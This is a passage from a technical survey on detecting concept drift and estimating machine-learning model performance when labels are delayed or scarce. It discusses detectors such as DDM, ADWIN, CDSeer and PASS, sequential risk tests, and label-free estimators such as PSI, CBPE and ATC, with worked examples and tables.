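When labels arrive 10,000 cases late, a label-based detector needs at least that long to respond to a drift. Yet SeqDrift2's average time to detection is given as 5,100 cases on two streams. This is apparently because the calculation divides the total delay by all eight of its alarms instead of the four correct ones, which makes a detector with more false alarms look faster.

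Multivariate, a label-free detector in the survey, didn't react to a difference in labels alone, and neither did Solozobov's loan monitors. Multivariate raised the same median number of alarms on two streams with the same kind of inputs but different labeling rules.

### Revising predictions while labels are pending

A model that keeps learning may give a better prediction for a case if the operator runs it again while the label is pending. In *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet (2020) study this practice, which they call continuous re-evaluation. The model makes its initial prediction when the case arrives and its final prediction just before the label arrives. They divide the time between the two into B equal periods and compute the accuracy of the predictions current during each period.

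To get a single score, they take a weighted average of these accuracies. The accuracy in period b gets the weight

α^(−b/B),

where b = 0 stands for the initial prediction. With α = 1, all periods count equally. With α = 2, a prediction made near the end of the wait counts half as much as the initial one.

The right weighting depends on how long a prediction stays useful. Passengers look at a display of bus arrival times until the bus comes, so every revision helps. A bankruptcy forecast is much more useful early on, and a warning that a machine will break is no use moments before it does. A revised fraud score can't stop a payment the bank has already approved, though it might lead the bank to block the card before the next one.

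If every label has the same delay and the model learns only from labeled cases, in order, then its final prediction for each case is the one it would have made with full labels, apart from any randomness in training. This is because, just before the label of case i arrives, the model has trained on the labels of all earlier cases, as it would have with no delay. The accuracy gap is then the difference between final and initial accuracy.

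Grzenda and colleagues compared seven methods on a stream of forest-cover records whose labels arrived 1,000 cases late. Adaptive Random Forest had the best final accuracy, at 80.9%, but ranked fifth on initial accuracy, at 51.1%. Naive Bayes, a much simpler method, ranked fourth on final accuracy, at 70.9%, but first on initial accuracy, at 61.1%. An operator who chose a method from full-label results would have picked Adaptive Random Forest and lost ten points of initial accuracy. The same method had the best initial and final accuracy on only one of the six streams in the study.

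Revisions can also reduce accuracy. This happened on a stream of electricity prices, for part of the wait for labels, with a nearest-neighbor method, which predicts from the most similar recent cases. Prices move in cycles, so the latest cases aren't always the most relevant.

Re-evaluation can't score predictions for a case whose label never arrives. Grzenda and colleagues assume that every label eventually arrives, while Gomes and colleagues suggest using only the labeled cases when some labels are missing. Using only those cases brings back the risk of bias if the labels aren't missing at random.

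### Where revision made up for the delay

*When Does Oversampling Help?*, by Awad and Sengar, applies re-evaluation to 15 classifiers on 12 streams, six synthetic and six real. Six of the classifiers are ordinary stream learners. The other nine also rebalance the training data, mostly by adding examples of the rare class (oversampling). The score is the geometric mean of the two classes' recalls (G-mean), which is zero for a model that misses every rare case.

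On the synthetic streams, the delay d is set using the delay-to-drift ratio, ρ = d / W, where W is the number of cases over which the drift occurs. In the gradual streams W is 10,000, so delays of 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 cases give ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2. In the abrupt streams W is 1, so the same delays give ratios of 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000.

G-mean fell as the delay grew, but it did not clearly differ between abrupt and gradual drift, even though their ratios were very different. A simple explanation is that the total lag in the labels is the same for both. Let p(t) be the share of cases at time t that follow the new pattern. The newest labels reflect p(t − d), so they lag by p(t) − p(t − d). Summed over the whole stream, this lag equals d however long the change takes. The average loss in performance over a long stream therefore depends mainly on the delay. The ratio determines how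 bad the worst moment is, because for a steady change the largest lag is ρ or 1, whichever is smaller.

Re-evaluation raised the G-mean of every oversampling method on every synthetic stream. On the real streams, where W is unknown, Awad and Sengar set the delay to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the stream's length, and the results varied.

| Real stream | Drifts detected | Loss from delay | Change in G-mean from revision |
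|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype (forest cover) | 45 | Severe; several methods lost over half their score | Above 0.15 for several methods, at most 0.247 |
| KDD Cup (network attacks) | 64 | Small for most methods | Clear gain, larger at longer delays |
| Electricity (prices) | 76 | Sharp at the shortest delay, then level | Mostly 0.005 to 0.025 |
| Insects | 74 | Almost none | Within 0.015 of zero |
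| PAKDD (credit applications) | 0 | Almost none | Within 0.01 of zero |
| CreditCard (fraud) | 1 | Almost none | Mostly near zero |

On the last three streams, there was little lost performance to recover. Performance on Insects barely dropped despite 74 detected drifts, so the number of drifts is a poor guide to how much delay hurts performance.

Performance on Electricity fell a lot and recovered little, probably because the study revised its predictions only once for every 100 labels that arrived. The latest revision could therefore be up to 100 labels out of date. A delay of only 45 cases caused most of the loss on Electricity, so the revisions were often too old to help.

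The same schedule explains why re-evaluation looks so effective elsewhere. The last revision comes at most 100 labels before the true answer, so it is nearly the same as the prediction made with full labels. For example, Adaptive Random Forest had a revised G-mean of 0.656 on the synthetic streams at all three ratios. The gains show how much the delay had worsened the initial predictions, but they help only an operator who can still act at the end of the wait.

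The best methods on the synthetic streams mostly did badly on the real ones. Awad and Sengar judged methods by G-mean and by the number of extra training examples they used, and recommended those that no other method beat on both measures. UOB, which gives the common class less weight in training, had the highest G-mean at every ratio on the synthetic streams. On the real streams, they recommended it only for CreditCard. An oversampler paired with a nearest-neighbor model had also looked promising on the synthetic streams, but other methods beat it on all six real streams.

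The synthetic streams covered a narrow range of conditions. All six came from the same family of generators, had a single drift each and differed only in class balance and the speed of the drift. The real streams had between 0 and 76 detected drifts, and their rare class made up between 0.17% and 42% of cases. Where drift was frequent, ordinary learners that adapt to it had already recovered most of the lost performance. On KDD Cup they reached a G-mean of 0.996, which left almost no room for improvement, but on PAKDD the rare class was hard to recognize and heavy rebalancing helped.

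Even the real-data results may not hold for longer delays. The longest delay on CreditCard was about 2,850 payments, whereas the bank in the running example has 120,000 payments waiting for labels. The bank can measure how that wait affects its model only by running a replay with its own delay.

### Errors that flatter a method

An experimenter who tries ten window lengths on the whole stream and reports the best is tuning on labels that would not yet have arrived. The chosen window may suit a drift that nobody could have known about at the time. Repeating the test with settings chosen only from labels released by each date reveals the error, because the score falls. Awad and Sengar avoided this by leaving every learner at its default settings, on the grounds that tuning under delay is an open problem. This is fair in one sense, but it penalizes methods with poor defaults. An operator can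 instead tune on an early stretch of the stream, with the real delay in place, and then keep the settings fixed for the rest.

**Scoring with immediate labels.** Some experimenters run the whole test with no label delay, or report final predictions as though the model had made them when the cases arrived. This error shows up as a score that hardly changes as the delay grows, even though the stream is drifting. Reporting initial accuracy next to final accuracy makes it easy to spot.

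**Unequal computation.** In the experiments by Komorniczak and colleagues, the neural network scored 76.8% with DDM and prompt labels, but only 74.5% with an "oracle" that was given the time of every drift. DDM did better because its needless alarms led to more training. It retrained the network in 3.2% of chunks, or about 16 times per stream, compared with 5 for the oracle. To control for this, the experimenter can count training steps and add a baseline that retrains equally often on a fixed schedule. Rebalancing methods need the same check. On Covertype, the best one in the study by Awad and Sengar raised G-mean from 0.893 to 0.916, but it used 5.9 million extra training examples, about ten times the length of the stream.

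If today's label is usually the same as yesterday's, a method can score well by copying the last label it saw. Grzenda and colleagues included a "no-change" classifier that does only this. On the electricity stream, its final accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 71.6% for the best real model, but its initial accuracy was 49.8%. A large accuracy gap between full and limited labels on such a stream may therefore only mean that the model no longer has a fresh label to copy. Including a no-change classifier in both runs reveals this problem, because a model that can't beat it with full labels has probably learned little from the inputs.

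## Detecting degradation from few or late labels

An operator who checks a model against labels has to distinguish a real fall in accuracy from random variation in the sample. The number of labels needed depends mostly on the size of the fall. The label rate and delay determine how long the operator waits for them.

### How many labels, and how long to wait

Suppose a model has been 90% accurate and the operator wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 85%. The operator checks n random labeled cases and raises an alarm if too many are errors. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power), the number of labels needed is about

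n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²,

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives about 250 labels for a fall to 85% and about 5,700 for a fall to 89%. The size of the fall enters as a square, so a fall one-fifth as large needs more than 20 times as many labels.

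The wait is n divided by the number of labels per day, plus the delay. At 1,000 predictions a day with 1% labeled, the operator gets ten labels a day.

| Fall in accuracy | Labels needed | Wait with full labels | Wait with 1% labeled | Wait with 1% labeled, 30 days late | Extra errors during the last wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 250 | 6 hours | 25 days | 55 days | 2,750 |
| 90% to 89% | 5,700 | 6 days | 570 days | 600 days | 6,000 |

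The smaller fall does more total damage because it takes so long to confirm. For the five-point fall, getting each label sooner would help most, because the label delay accounts for more than half of the wait. The delay hardly matters for the one-point fall, but doubling the label rate would save 285 days.

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the operator knows the old accuracy exactly and every case in the new sample came after the fall. If the operator has to estimate the old accuracy from an equally large sample, detection takes about 540 labels in each sample for the larger fall and 11,600 for the smaller one. The operator also doesn't know when the fall happened, so the new sample may include cases from before it.

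Rare events make the wait even longer. For the bank in the running example, confirming that recall has dropped from 80% to 70% takes about 110 labeled frauds, or nearly four months of payments at one fraud a day. If the bank learned the labels of only a random 5% of payments, collecting that many labeled frauds would take six years.

### How DDM and ADWIN work

Error-based detectors check the model continuously, so the operator doesn't have to choose a date to test. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) describes the Drift Detection Method (DDM) as the most widely used of these detectors.

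1. After the i-th label, DDM computes the error rate p over all labels since its last reset, and the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. It stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s rises above p_min + 2 s_min, DDM gives a warning, and the operator starts saving cases for retraining.
4. If p + s rises above p_min + 3 s_min, DDM raises an alarm. The operator retrains the model on the saved cases and resets the detector.

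Suppose the model makes 1,000 predictions a day, is 90% accurate for 100 days and then drops to 85%. With full labels, DDM has processed 100,000 labels by the drop, so s_min is only about 0.1 points and the alarm level is 10.3%. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the error rate takes about 4,000 more labels, or four days, to reach that level. This is many more than the 250 labels of the one-off test because DDM averages over its whole history, which dilutes the new errors.

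With 1% of cases labeled, DDM has received 1,000 labels before the drop. The alarm level is 12.8%, and reaching it takes about 700 labels, or 70 days. If the drop comes after ten stable days, DDM has 100 labels and an alarm level of about 19%. This level is above the new error rate of 15%, so DDM may never raise an alarm.

DDM has the opposite problem when errors are very rare. If the 30 labels it usually waits for contain no errors, p_min and s_min are both zero and the next error sets off an alarm. For a model that errs once in 1,000 cases, those 30 labels contain no errors 97% of the time.

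ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent errors and tries cutting it in two at many points. Suppose a cut leaves n₀ older and n₁ newer labels, n in all. In its simplest form, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part if the two error rates differ by more than

√( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ sets the false-alarm rate. With δ = 0.05 and full labels, ADWIN detects the same drop after about 3,300 labels, slightly sooner than DDM.

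With 1% of cases labeled, the detector doesn't detect the drop. Because m is always below n₀ (1,000 here), no difference smaller than about 8.7 points can trigger an alarm, however many new labels come in. Common software uses a tighter threshold and needs fewer labels, but a short labeled history still limits what it can detect, as in the tests by Alencar and colleagues.

Late labels have a simpler effect. If every label is 30 days late, the detector receives the same errors in the same order and raises the same alarm 30 days later. Retraining complicates this because the labels that arrive over the next 30 days still belong to the old model's predictions. A reset detector would attribute these errors to the new model unless the operator records which model made each prediction. Fraud labels also arrive long before those of genuine payments, so a detector that processes labels as they arrive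 would receive mostly frauds at first. The bank should therefore feed payments to the detector in order and only after their 120-day window has closed.

Xu and Klabjan try to shorten the wait by combining six signals. Two of them need labels: a moving average of the late error rate, and how much the late labels would change the model's parameters. The other four use only the inputs and the model's confidence. Each signal goes through a rule like DDM's, and the system retrains the model after a form of majority vote. The four label-free signals can react early if the inputs change. Under pure concept drift, however, only the two label-based signals should react, and two votes out of six would not trigger retraining under a simple majority.

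### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a test run once. If the operator runs a new test on new labels every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Retesting a growing sample raises the rate more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but a false alarm is still certain to happen eventually.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with simulated coin tosses that came up heads 60% of the time. They computed a standard lower bound on the rate of heads, which should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong that often when they computed it once per run, but when they updated it throughout runs of 1,000 tosses, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

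A common remedy is to divide the permitted 10% among the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried checking every 25 tosses and giving each check half the allowance of the one before. The bound then stopped tightening as data accumulated, because each halving requires stronger evidence and 25 new tosses provide only about enough to offset it. The bound stays 11 to 12 points below the observed rate, too loose to detect small changes. Reducing the allowance more slowly worked better, but the bound was still looser than one designed for continuous checking.

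### A test that allows continuous checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitoring test on bounds of that kind. It tracks risk, the model's expected loss. If each error counts as 1 and each correct prediction as 0, the risk is the error rate.

1. From a labeled reference sample, the operator computes an upper bound U on the model's original risk. The chance that U is too low is at most δ/2.
2. As labels arrive, the operator updates a lower bound Lₜ on the current risk. The chance that Lₜ is ever too high, at any time t, is at most δ/2.
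3. The test raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε, where ε is the increase in risk that the operator is willing to tolerate.

If the risk has not risen by more than ε, the test can raise an alarm only if one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is therefore at most δ, however often the operator checks. The tolerance also keeps harmless shifts from setting off the alarm. In one experiment with a tolerance of ten points, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a classifier trained on clean ones. The only distortion that consistently set off the alarm was moving the digits sideways or up and down, although it was probably the mildest to a human eye.

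The guarantee still holds when labels arrive late. The operator updates Lₜ whenever a batch of labels comes in, and the test works as before, only later. The test can also run on a random 1% of cases. But labels must not arrive sooner for errors than for correct predictions, so the bank would again have to wait for each payment's window to close. Podkopaev and Ramdas present the test as suitable for delayed batches, but their main experiments include no delay.

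The guarantee requires many labels. In one of their simulations, a reference sample of 1,000 cases put U about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. Suppose that rate was 10% and the tolerance is two points. U is then 12.5%, and the lower bound has to exceed 14.5%. If the true error rate has risen to 15%, even an ordinary bound, computed once, would need nearly 20,000 labels to exceed 14.5%, and a bound that allows continuous checking would need more. A larger reference sample reduces the number of labels needed, since quadrupling its size roughly halves the 2.5-point gap.

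The version of the test that allows for drift is slow to detect a gradual or late change because it tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If a model has a 10% error rate for 100 days and then a 20% error rate, the average takes another 100 days to reach 15%. The operator can avoid this by starting a new test at regular intervals, but this weakens the guarantee. If a new test starts after every label, the guarantee is only that false alarms will be at least 1/δ labels apart on average, which is 20 labels for δ = 0.05.

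### The case for hypothesis tests in medicine

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues that hospitals should monitor diagnostic and risk-scoring models with formal hypothesis tests. It cites a 2024 review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Clinicians often check models by hand and at irregular intervals, so a degraded model may harm patients before anyone notices the decline.

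The paper proposes three tests. The first checks whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance since deployment, and the second checks whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. The third checks for changes in which patients the model gets wrong, since average accuracy can hide a decline in one group.

The main argument for such tests is that they are reproducible and have stated error rates, which suits a regulator. The paper finds the alternatives weaker. Models that continually update themselves need frequent labels and have no fixed version to audit. Bayesian change-point detection needs prior probabilities that clinics rarely have. Conformal methods test whether new cases look like interchangeable draws from the same source as the old ones, but they rely on an assumption that correlated hospital data often violates.

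The paper makes a good case for stating error rates, but it doesn't solve the shortage of labels, which it lists as an open problem. Many of the tests it recommends, such as the t-test, control false alarms only if the hospital decides in advance when to run them. The paper also has the hospital conclude that performance is stable whenever a test finds no significant drop. With 50 labels, a test at the 5% level detects a fall from 90% to 85% only about one time in five, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that performance is stable. Alongside the result, a hospital should report the smallest fall its test could reliably have detected.

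### Asking for labels only after a suspicion

A detector can use fewer labels by running a label-free test continuously and requesting labels only when the test indicates possible degradation. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) presents two detectors that work this way.

The first, HHT-CU, tracks the uncertainty of the model's predictions. If average uncertainty rises significantly, the detector requests labels for the N cases before that point and the N cases after it, where N is the size of the original training set. It trains a classifier on each set and tests it on the other. If either classifier makes many more errors than classifiers trained and tested on random splits of the same cases, the detector confirms the drift.

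HHT-AG instead compares each input feature's distribution in a reference window with its distribution in a recent one. If any feature's distribution has changed, it requests labels for both windows and checks whether the joint distribution of that feature and the label has changed too.

On seven of eight synthetic streams, HHT-CU used 13% to 35% of the labels and HHT-AG used 34% to 98%. The table gives results for two real streams, newsgroup messages (USENET1) and sensor data on people's posture. HDDM is a more sensitive detector that, like DDM, uses every label.

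| Stream | Detector | Labels used | Drifts found | Average delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENET1 | HHT-CU | 31% | 100% | 13 |
| USENET1 | DDM | 100% | 75% | 18 |
| USENET1 | HDDM | 100% | 100% | 18 |
| Posture | HHT-CU | 15% | 100% | 2,422 |
| Posture | HHT-AG | 18% | 100% | 406 |
| Posture | DDM | 100% | 75% | 3,319 |
| Posture | HDDM | 100% | 100% | 689 |

HHT-CU beat DDM on both streams with far fewer labels, though on Posture it was much slower than HDDM. HHT-AG was the fastest on Posture but detected no drift on USENET1. The reported delays for HHT-CU are too short because they end when the detector first flags a possible drift. It can't confirm the drift until N more cases have arrived and an expert has labeled them, which takes at least 30 days if the labels are 30 days late.

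The eighth synthetic stream, 4CR, shows the main weakness of this approach. Its labels change while its inputs keep the same distribution. Both detectors requested no labels and missed every drift, while DDM and HDDM detected the drifts reliably. An operator who requests labels only after a label-free alarm will therefore miss pure concept drift.

### Asking for a few labels all the time

In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) avoid this weakness by requesting a few labels regularly, even when nothing looks suspicious. Their detector, CDSeer, clusters the latest 1,000 cases by similarity and asks an expert to label one case from each cluster. The expert can skip a case or swap it for an easier one from the same cluster.

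CDSeer keeps only the 15 newest labels by default. It spreads them to the other cases in the window, giving similar cases the same label, and trains a second model, the inspector, on the result. It then uses the inspector's predictions in place of true labels and monitors how often the deployed model disagrees with them. CDSeer raises an alarm if disagreement rises sharply.

In the main tests, CDSeer requested labels for only 0.6% to 0.8% of cases. ECHO, an earlier detector also designed to save labels, needed at least 48% on five of the six streams. The first three streams below have known drifts, none of which changed the inputs. The other three have no known drifts, so Pham and colleagues used the alarms of a detector that had every label as the standard.

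| Stream | Share of alarms that were right | Share of drifts found |
|---|---|---|
| Network routers | 71% | 100% |
| SEA (synthetic) | 62% | 80% |
| Sine (synthetic) | 48% | 80% |
| Electricity prices | 30% | 73% |
| Rainfall | 15% | 80% |
| Computing jobs at Google | 18% | 36% |

CDSeer can therefore detect pure concept drift with very few labels, but many of its alarms are false. Pham and colleagues argue that an expert can quickly rule these out. A network engineer may be able to do so by looking at a router, but a lender would have to wait for loans to mature. The label count also appears to exclude the labels needed for retraining. On the SEA stream, CDSeer's 0.6% label rate amounts to fewer than 100 labels, while the fully labeled detector in the same study triggered retraining on 1,000 labels after each alarm. If CDSeer's alarms led to similar retraining, the false alarms would require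 far more labels than the monitoring.

Pham and colleagues don't report how long CDSeer takes to detect a drift, but its design allows a rough estimate. At a label rate of 0.6%, the detector needs about 2,500 cases to replace all 15 stored labels, and until then some of them may describe the old pattern. Any delay in receiving labels adds to the wait.

### Drift confined to one region

A drift that affects 1% of the input space barely changes the overall error rate. If an operator labels 20 random cases at a time, only one case in every five batches, on average, comes from the affected region. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) presents PASS, a method that looks for such drifts more efficiently, and tests it on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class.

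PASS can request up to 20 labels per time step and divides them between two kinds of search. The first picks past labeled cases with probability proportional to their squared error and requests labels for points close to them. The second divides the input space into cells and favors those it has not visited for a long time. Pyeon and colleagues recommend using 20% to 50% of the labels for the second kind. PASS then tracks a moving average of how widely the errors vary, or of the largest errors, and raises an alarm when the average gets too high.

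In simulations with a sudden drift in 1% of the input space, PASS took on average 39% less time than random sampling to raise an alarm. The table shows its average delay on a test function with two inputs when 20% of the budget is spent on neglected cells. Drift size is in multiples of the random noise in the labels.

| Size of drift | 1% of space affected | 3% of space affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × noise | 120 steps | 76 steps |
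| 2 × noise | 41 steps | 19 steps |
| 3 × noise | 18 steps | 7 steps |

Pyeon and colleagues set the alarm level so that a false alarm would occur every 200 steps on average. A delay of 120 steps is not much better than no detection, since a false alarm would often have gone off in that time anyway. The method is clearly useful for large drifts, where the delay of 18 steps corresponds to about 360 labels.

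PASS requests labels for points that it generates itself. This is possible in a simulation or a laboratory, but a bank can't request a payment with given features, so it would have to label the most similar real one. PASS also deliberately favors cases with large errors, so the sample's average error overstates the model's overall error. The operator can't use that average in the sequential test described above without reweighting. Labels chosen for detection also may not be the best ones for retraining.

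### How label delay postpones an alarm

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* includes a mental-health simulation, built from a survey of technology workers, in which labels arrive late and the drift is not visible in the inputs. The classifier predicts whether a person has sought treatment, and it relies heavily on whether the person's mental health interferes with work. Over 20 steps of 500 cases each, the simulation weakens the link between interference and treatment by up to half, as might happen if people turned to self-help.

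The label-free monitors failed in different ways as precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor of the combined pattern of the inputs never raised an alarm, and a test of the three most influential features never found a significant change. A third monitor, which tracked the largest change in any of the 22 features, raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 measurements, including step 2, when precision was still 0.78. Its alarms didn't follow the size of the drift. With so many features, one will often cross the threshold by chance, just as repeated checks over time can produce false alarms.

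The label-based detector, which raises an alarm when precision drops by five points, gave the following results. The last two rows extrapolate past the end of the simulation by adding the delay to the time of the first alarm.

| Label delay | First alarm | Days since the drift began |
|---|---|---|
| None | Step 6 | 10 |
| One week (4 steps) | Step 10 | 17 |
| One month (18 steps) | None in the simulation; step 24 if it had continued | 40 |
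| One year (219 steps) | None in the simulation; step 225 if it had continued | 375 |

Even with instant labels, the alarm at step 6 was partly luck. Each step contains about 270 positive predictions, so the measured precision has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a five-point drop is only two standard errors. A detector with this threshold would raise a false alarm in about 40% of 20-step runs without drift, even if the starting precision were known exactly. After step 6, the detector did not fire for three steps, then fired continuously from step 10. With labels a week late, continuous alarms began at step 14.

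The experimenters propose testing a model's weak points before deployment. They weakened five links in the simulator one at a time, and precision fell below 0.70 only when they weakened the link between interference and treatment. This happened when the link was about a third weaker, though estimates from repeated simulations ranged from 21% to 44%. Their results table also lists an alarm at step 14 for this method, which is misleading because the method doesn't use live data and can't detect when a real drift begins. Operators can use it to decide which relation to check first when labels are scarce, for example by regularly asking a small sample of people whose work is affected whether they have sought treatment.

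## Estimating performance before any labels arrive

While waiting for labels, an operator can still check whether the inputs have changed and try to estimate whether performance has fallen. Monitoring dashboards usually show input changes, which operators often mistake for changes in performance.

### Changed inputs versus worse predictions

Suppose an insurer's model sorts claims into valid and invalid ones and is 95% accurate on both car claims and home claims. Home claims then rise from 10% to 40% of the total. A common monitor, the population stability index (PSI), measures such a change as

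PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the old share of category i and pᵢ its new share. Here the PSI is 0.54, far above the 0.2 that financial firms typically treat as significant, according to Solozobov. Yet the model is still 95% accurate.

Now suppose the mix of claims stays the same, but a court ruling changes which home claims are valid, and accuracy on them drops to 55%. Overall accuracy falls to 91% while the PSI stays at zero. No input monitor can detect this drop because only the correct labels have changed, not the inputs, as in the two worlds described earlier.

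In tests, monitors that use no labels have both raised false alarms and missed drift. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) compared several monitors on eight public datasets, including PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the difference between two distributions. Both easily detected changes in the inputs, but they raised too many false alarms to show when performance was degrading. Solozobov's test used about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for labels. A combination of label-free indicators detected all the covariate shift and all the drift that changed both the inputs and their relation to the labels, but none of the concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, offer a faster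 way to compare large sets of inputs but acknowledge that it has the same limit.

To estimate performance without labels, an operator has to assume something about how inputs or scores relate to errors. The main estimators differ in this assumption.

### Reweighting old labeled cases

Importance weighting reuses old cases that already have labels. It counts a case more heavily if cases like it have become more common:

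estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) cᵢ, with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Here n is the number of old cases, and cᵢ is 1 if the model was right about case i and 0 if it was wrong.

Suppose the insurer's model is 96% accurate on car claims and 80% on home claims. When home claims go from 10% to 40% of the total, each old home claim gets a weight of 4 and each old car claim a weight of 2/3. The estimated accuracy falls from 94.4% to 89.6%. The estimate is also noisier, because the 10% of old cases that are home claims now carry 40% of the weight. A standard rule of thumb, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 1,000 old cases with these weights an effective sample size of about 500.

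When there are many features, the weights can't be computed by counting, so the usual solution is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this and caps every weight at 5.

The method assumes covariate shift, and the old cases must cover the range of new inputs. If the insurer starts insuring boats, no weighting of car and home claims will show how well the model handles boat claims.

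### Averaging confidence and counting doubtful cases

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) uses the model's own scores. A model's scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 turn out to be positive. The model's confidence in a prediction is its score p if it predicts positive and 1 − p if it predicts negative. With calibrated scores, average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas that the open-source library NannyML uses to estimate each kind of outcome:

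- true positives: the sum of p over all positive predictions
- false positives: the sum of 1 − p over all positive predictions
- true negatives: the sum of 1 − p over all negative predictions
- false negatives: the sum of p over all negative predictions

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's error rate on new data by counting low-confidence predictions. The operator uses old labeled data to find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on that data. The estimated error rate is then the share of new cases below the same threshold.

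In the example below, the model predicts positive if p is at least 0.5. It was wrong on 20% of the old labeled cases. The ATC threshold is 0.68 because 20% of all those cases, right or wrong, had a confidence below 0.68.

| Score p | Prediction | Confidence | Below 0.68? | True label | True label after drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Positive | 0.95 | No | Positive | Negative |
| 0.90 | Positive | 0.90 | No | Positive | Negative |
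| 0.85 | Positive | 0.85 | No | Positive | Negative |
| 0.70 | Positive | 0.70 | No | Positive | Positive |
| 0.65 | Positive | 0.65 | Yes | Negative | Negative |
| 0.40 | Negative | 0.60 | Yes | Positive | Positive |
| 0.30 | Negative | 0.70 | No | Negative | Negative |
| 0.20 | Negative | 0.80 | No | Negative | Negative |
| 0.10 | Negative | 0.90 | No | Negative | Negative |
| 0.05 | Negative | 0.95 | No | Negative | Negative |

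The ten confidences add up to 8, so CBPE estimates an accuracy of 80%. Of the five positive predictions, the expected number correct is 4.05, so CBPE estimates a precision of 81%. Two of the ten cases are below the threshold, so ATC also estimates an accuracy of 80%. Both accuracy estimates are correct, since the model is right about eight of the ten cases.

Concept drift then changes the true labels of the three highest-scoring cases from positive to negative. The model is now right about only five cases, and its precision has dropped from 80% to 20%. The scores do not change, so CBPE still estimates 80% accuracy and 81% precision, and ATC still estimates 80% accuracy.

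ATC has an advantage over average confidence when a model is overconfident. If predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 80% of the time, average confidence overestimates accuracy by ten points, whereas ATC sets its threshold using actual errors. But ATC still assumes that confidence and error are related as they were in the old data.

Even with perfect calibration, an estimate from ten predictions is very rough. Its standard error in this example is about 12 points, and reducing that to 1.2 would take 1,000 similar predictions. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derived confidence intervals for average confidence. In their tests on synthetic data with covariate shift, average confidence often beat more complex estimators, although the ranking depended heavily on the case. Their intervals also rely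 on calibration, so even a narrow interval can miss the true accuracy if the scores are no longer calibrated.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which applies the same kind of averaging to safety classifiers, notes that a calibration fitted on one period's labels may not hold after the traffic changes. Until the operator can refit it on new labels, they can only assume that it still holds. Solozobov adds that CBPE typically overestimates performance under concept drift.

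Rare classes require very accurate calibration. Suppose the bank's model scores 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and catches 80 of the frauds. For CBPE to estimate recall correctly, the scores of the payments the model lets through must average about 0.0002. If they average 0.0004, CBPE estimates 40 missed frauds instead of 20 and a recall of 67% instead of 80%, while its accuracy estimate hardly changes.

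Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* by calibrating each class separately and combining several measures of confidence. They tested their tool, MOVAL, in 6,572 settings across six image tasks and report a 43% smaller estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification. They mainly studied changes in how images are produced, such as a new scanner. These changes usually don't affect the correct answer, so the results may not carry over to fraud.

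### Disagreement between models

An operator can also compare the deployed model with a second one. When two classifiers f and g disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so

P(disagree) = P(f wrong) + P(g wrong) − 2 P(both wrong).

If two models are each wrong on 10% of cases and both are wrong on 5%, they disagree on 10%, which equals the error rate of each. The two rates match only because the models share half of their errors. If, after a change, each is wrong on 20% of cases and both are wrong on 18%, their disagreement falls to 4% even though the error rate has doubled. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, warn that models with the same design and training data may well make the same mistakes after a shift.

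STUDD, the method of Cerqueira and colleagues, detects changes in a stream by measuring disagreement between two models. The deployed model is the "teacher", and a "student" model trains on the same inputs with the teacher's predictions as labels. After launch, a standard drift detector monitors how often the student disagrees with the teacher. When the detector raises an alarm, the operator obtains labels for the latest 500 or 1,000 cases and retrains both models.

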